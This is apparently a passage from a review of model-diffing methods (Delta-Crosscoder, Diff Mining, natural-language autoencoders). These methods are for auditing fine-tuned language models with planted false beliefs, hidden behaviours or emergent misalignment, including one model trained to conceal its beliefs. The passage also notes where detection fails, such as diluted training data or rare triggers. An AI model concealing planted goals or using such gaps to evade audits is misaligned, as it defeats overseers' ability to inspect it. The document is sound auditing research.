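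By the same explanation, mixing ordinary web text into the training data should make the test harder. Minder and colleagues added such text to a fixed set of 40,000 documents about a false fact. One ordinary text for every ten documents already weakened the trace substantially, and with equal amounts, no agent averaged above 2. The Qwen and Gemma models still learned the false facts with only modest losses, while the Llama model learned them noticeably less well. So in Qwen and Gemma, the tool could no longer detect the planted property even though it was mostly still there.

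The 91% therefore reflects how these organisms were made as much as how well the tool works. Minder and colleagues report that ordinary chat tuning leaves little or no trace of this kind, presumably because its data cover so many subjects. A tool that does well on narrowly trained models may be detecting only a constant bias towards one topic, and could fail on a chat model.

### Delta-Crosscoder

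Standard crosscoders do surprisingly badly on these easy organisms. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to a bias towards shared latents, which take most of the places that BatchTopK allows. The bias is worse when the planted change is rare. Suppose a shared latent is active on one token in 100 and lowers the reconstruction error by 0.1 in each of the two models. On average, it lowers the total error by 0.002 per token. A latent for the planted change might lower the error by 1.0, but in only one model and on one token in 10,000, for an average of 0.0001 per token. Training therefore favours the shared latent by a factor of 20, even if the rare one controls the behaviour we care about.

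Their remedy builds on an idea of Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, who had set aside a group of latents for what the models share. Delta-Crosscoder makes 20% of the dictionary shared and gives those latents a larger allowance of active places. The other 80% have a separate, smaller allowance, so shared latents can't crowd them out. An extra loss then trains them to predict the difference between the models:

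$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \left\|\left(h^{\text{tuned}} - h^{\text{orig}}\right) - \left(W^{\text{tuned}} - W^{\text{orig}}\right)\begin{bmatrix}0\\ z_\Delta\end{bmatrix}\right\|^2.$$

Here $W^{\text{tuned}}$ and $W^{\text{orig}}$ hold the latents' directions in the two models, $z_\Delta$ contains the activation strengths of the non-shared latents, and the zero removes the shared latents from the prediction. Kassem and colleagues also had both models answer the same general prompts and trained the crosscoder on the answers, because the effects of fine-tuning are more visible in them than in web text.

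For each of ten organisms, Kassem and colleagues examined the three non-shared latents with the most lopsided directions. They counted an organism as solved if steering and the texts that activated a latent most strongly confirmed that it captured the planted change. Delta-Crosscoder solved all ten. The version with a designated shared group solved six, and a BatchTopK crosscoder with 400 active latents solved four. With 200 active latents, the BatchTopK crosscoder solved five according to one part of the paper and four according to another. The failures are misses, although the paper calls them "false positives". The people who judged success knew what had been planted, unlike the agents that Minder and colleagues used.

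In the emergently misaligned models, the method found two latents. One increases harmful answers in both the original and fine-tuned models. Steering towards the other makes both models refuse even harmless requests, and steering away from it makes them comply with harmful ones. Training on bad advice had thus also changed something about refusal, which a single vector for misalignment would not have revealed.

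The training text included the fine-tuning data by default, which makes the task easier. Kassem and colleagues left that data out for two kinds of organism and report similar latents. In that experiment, even the most lopsided latent had one direction only about 11% longer than the other. It would count as shared under the norm cutoffs from the earlier crosscoder work on chat tuning, so the method can find a latent that matters without showing that the concept is new to the tuned model. The two directions of a typical latent also had a cosine of only about 0.2, which is an angle of nearly 80 degrees. A short fine-tuning is unlikely to have turned most of a model's concepts that far, and the low cosines more likely come from how the dictionary was trained.

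A check for false alarms compared a Llama model with an identical copy of itself, and no latent stood out. This is a weak control because the difference between two identical models is exactly zero on every input, so there is nothing to learn from the extra loss. A copy fine-tuned on harmless, varied text would differ from the original in many unimportant ways, and would show whether the method wrongly flags any of them as a planted behaviour.

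Delta-Crosscoder did no better than the Activation Difference Lens. The two methods scored similarly on false facts and emergent misalignment, and both got perfect scores on the taboo model. The Activation Difference Lens scored higher on the model trained to express a love of cats. The comparison is rough because Kassem and colleagues took the Activation Difference Lens scores from its own paper, where an agent could question the models, while their own grader saw only a few texts and steered answers.

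### Reading the outputs alone

If the average activation difference is enough, one may not need activations at all. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, use only the logits, the scores a model gives to every possible next token before it turns them into probabilities. On each context $x$ from a collection of ordinary text, they compute

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{tuned}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{orig}}(x)$$

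for every token $v$, and note the 100 tokens whose scores rose most. They then count how often each token appears on these lists, typically over the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts. The fine-tuned model doesn't have to say "chocolate" for the method to notice it. It's enough that the token becomes slightly less improbable in many places.

On models trained on false facts about cake, Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than the activation difference at every mixture of cake documents and ordinary text, up to two ordinary texts per cake document. Agents that used its tokens also scored higher. This is encouraging because the earlier method had failed when ordinary text was mixed into the training data. But the comparison covers one family of model organisms built on a small Qwen model, and it used the logit lens (a direct conversion of an activation into token scores) to read the activation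 difference. Minder and colleagues had already found that the logit lens was weaker than Patchscope for this purpose.

A tougher test used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, such as chocolate in any recipe. Its makers then trained it to conceal these beliefs. Kocher and colleagues report that one pass over web text produced lists of tokens, which included tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. "Chocolate" appeared on the lists in 12.5% of contexts and "Kotlin" (a programming language) in 14.9%.

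An auditor would still have to pick out the relevant words and infer the beliefs from them. Words like "for" and "in" appeared in more than 7% of contexts, so the margin over ordinary words isn't enormous. It's also easier to connect "math" or "Tech" with a belief when one already has the list of beliefs, and "chocolate" gives the subject of a belief without its content. The results also depend on the choice of text. Multilingual text brought up names of colours, which match a belief about answers in Spanish, and maths problems brought up "odds", which matches one about probabilities. A behaviour that depends on an unusual trigger could go undetected unless the text happened to include that trigger.

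Logits reflect changes throughout the network, including those in later layers, which a crosscoder at the middle layer can't detect. For the same reason, they don't show where a change happened. A higher logit for "chocolate" could come from a new concept, a moved one, or an old one that now has more influence on the output.

### Describing a difference in words

Natural-language autoencoders replace the dictionary with ordinary sentences. One component, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a short description, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for an accurate round trip, by

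$$r = -2\left(1-\cos(h,\hat h)\right).$$

An SAE can only describe an activation with the latents it has learned, while a sentence can in principle express anything. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave the verbalizer the difference $h^{\text{tuned}} - h^{\text{orig}}$ instead of a single activation.

The verbalizer had been trained only on whole activations from one model, so it wasn't obvious that this would work. The first test used word analogies, adding the activations for "king" and "woman" and subtracting the one for "man". At the position of the word itself, the descriptions included the right answer 80% to 87% of the time and almost never included the subtracted word. The verbalizer evidently handles sums and differences of activations sensibly. It also worked on lightly fine-tuned models without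 retraining, and its accuracy dropped noticeably only for the largest of four models.

The verbalizer named the secret word for most of the taboo models, and further training on activation differences improved the result for models it hadn't seen. On emergent misalignment, it did better than an agent that could only chat, but worse than the best diffing methods. The most informative tokens came before the user's prompt. Activations there can't depend on what the user asks, so the verbalizer was probably reading the same kind of constant shift that Minder and colleagues found.

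### Why learn a dictionary at all?

Computing averages and logit counts takes far less work than training a dictionary. An average difference takes 10,000 short texts, while Delta-Crosscoder needs about 200 million tokens for each pair of models. If the two simpler methods recover planted changes equally well, the extra work of training a dictionary needs some justification.

Kassem and colleagues answer that a dictionary gives a small set of separate parts to examine, usually one to three latents, each with example texts and a direction for steering, and that nobody has to question the model at length to interpret them. An average adds everything together. If fine-tuning changes concept 1 on a share $p_1$ of tokens and concept 2 on a share $p_2$, by amounts $s_1$ and $s_2$, then

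$$\bar\delta = p_1 s_1 \phi_1 + p_2 s_2 \phi_2.$$

If the amounts are equal, with $p_1 = 1$ and $p_2 = 0.001$, the second concept contributes a thousandth as much to $\bar\delta$ as the first, and nobody will find it there. A dictionary can give the second concept its own latent because the concept appears on different tokens from the first, as with the harmfulness and refusal latents. But this only works if the training text includes those tokens, and standard crosscoders missed even changes that affected nearly every token.

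Wang and colleagues, by contrast, say that the SAE immediately gave them hypotheses to test and that they made faster progress with it than with simpler methods. It also helped explain the behaviour. For a model trained on risky financial advice, Patchscope's top words are about investing, like the training data. They don't explain why the model would also give malicious answers to questions on other topics. The toxic persona latent suggests a reason, because the texts that activate it most come from pretraining data and show what the direction represented before fine-tuning.

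Dictionaries and differences can be combined. To separate two planted topics, Kocher and colleagues factorised their table of logit differences into groups of tokens that rise together. They got one group for baking, one for code and one for words in capital letters, an artefact of the headings in the synthetic documents. This factorisation is a small learned dictionary, with tokens in place of activation directions. Dumas and colleagues combined the two in a similar way by training an SAE on activation differences.

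To show that dictionaries also find things that methods using less compute miss, someone would have to plant a common change and a rare one in the same model, dilute both with ordinary text, and give every tool to the same agent.
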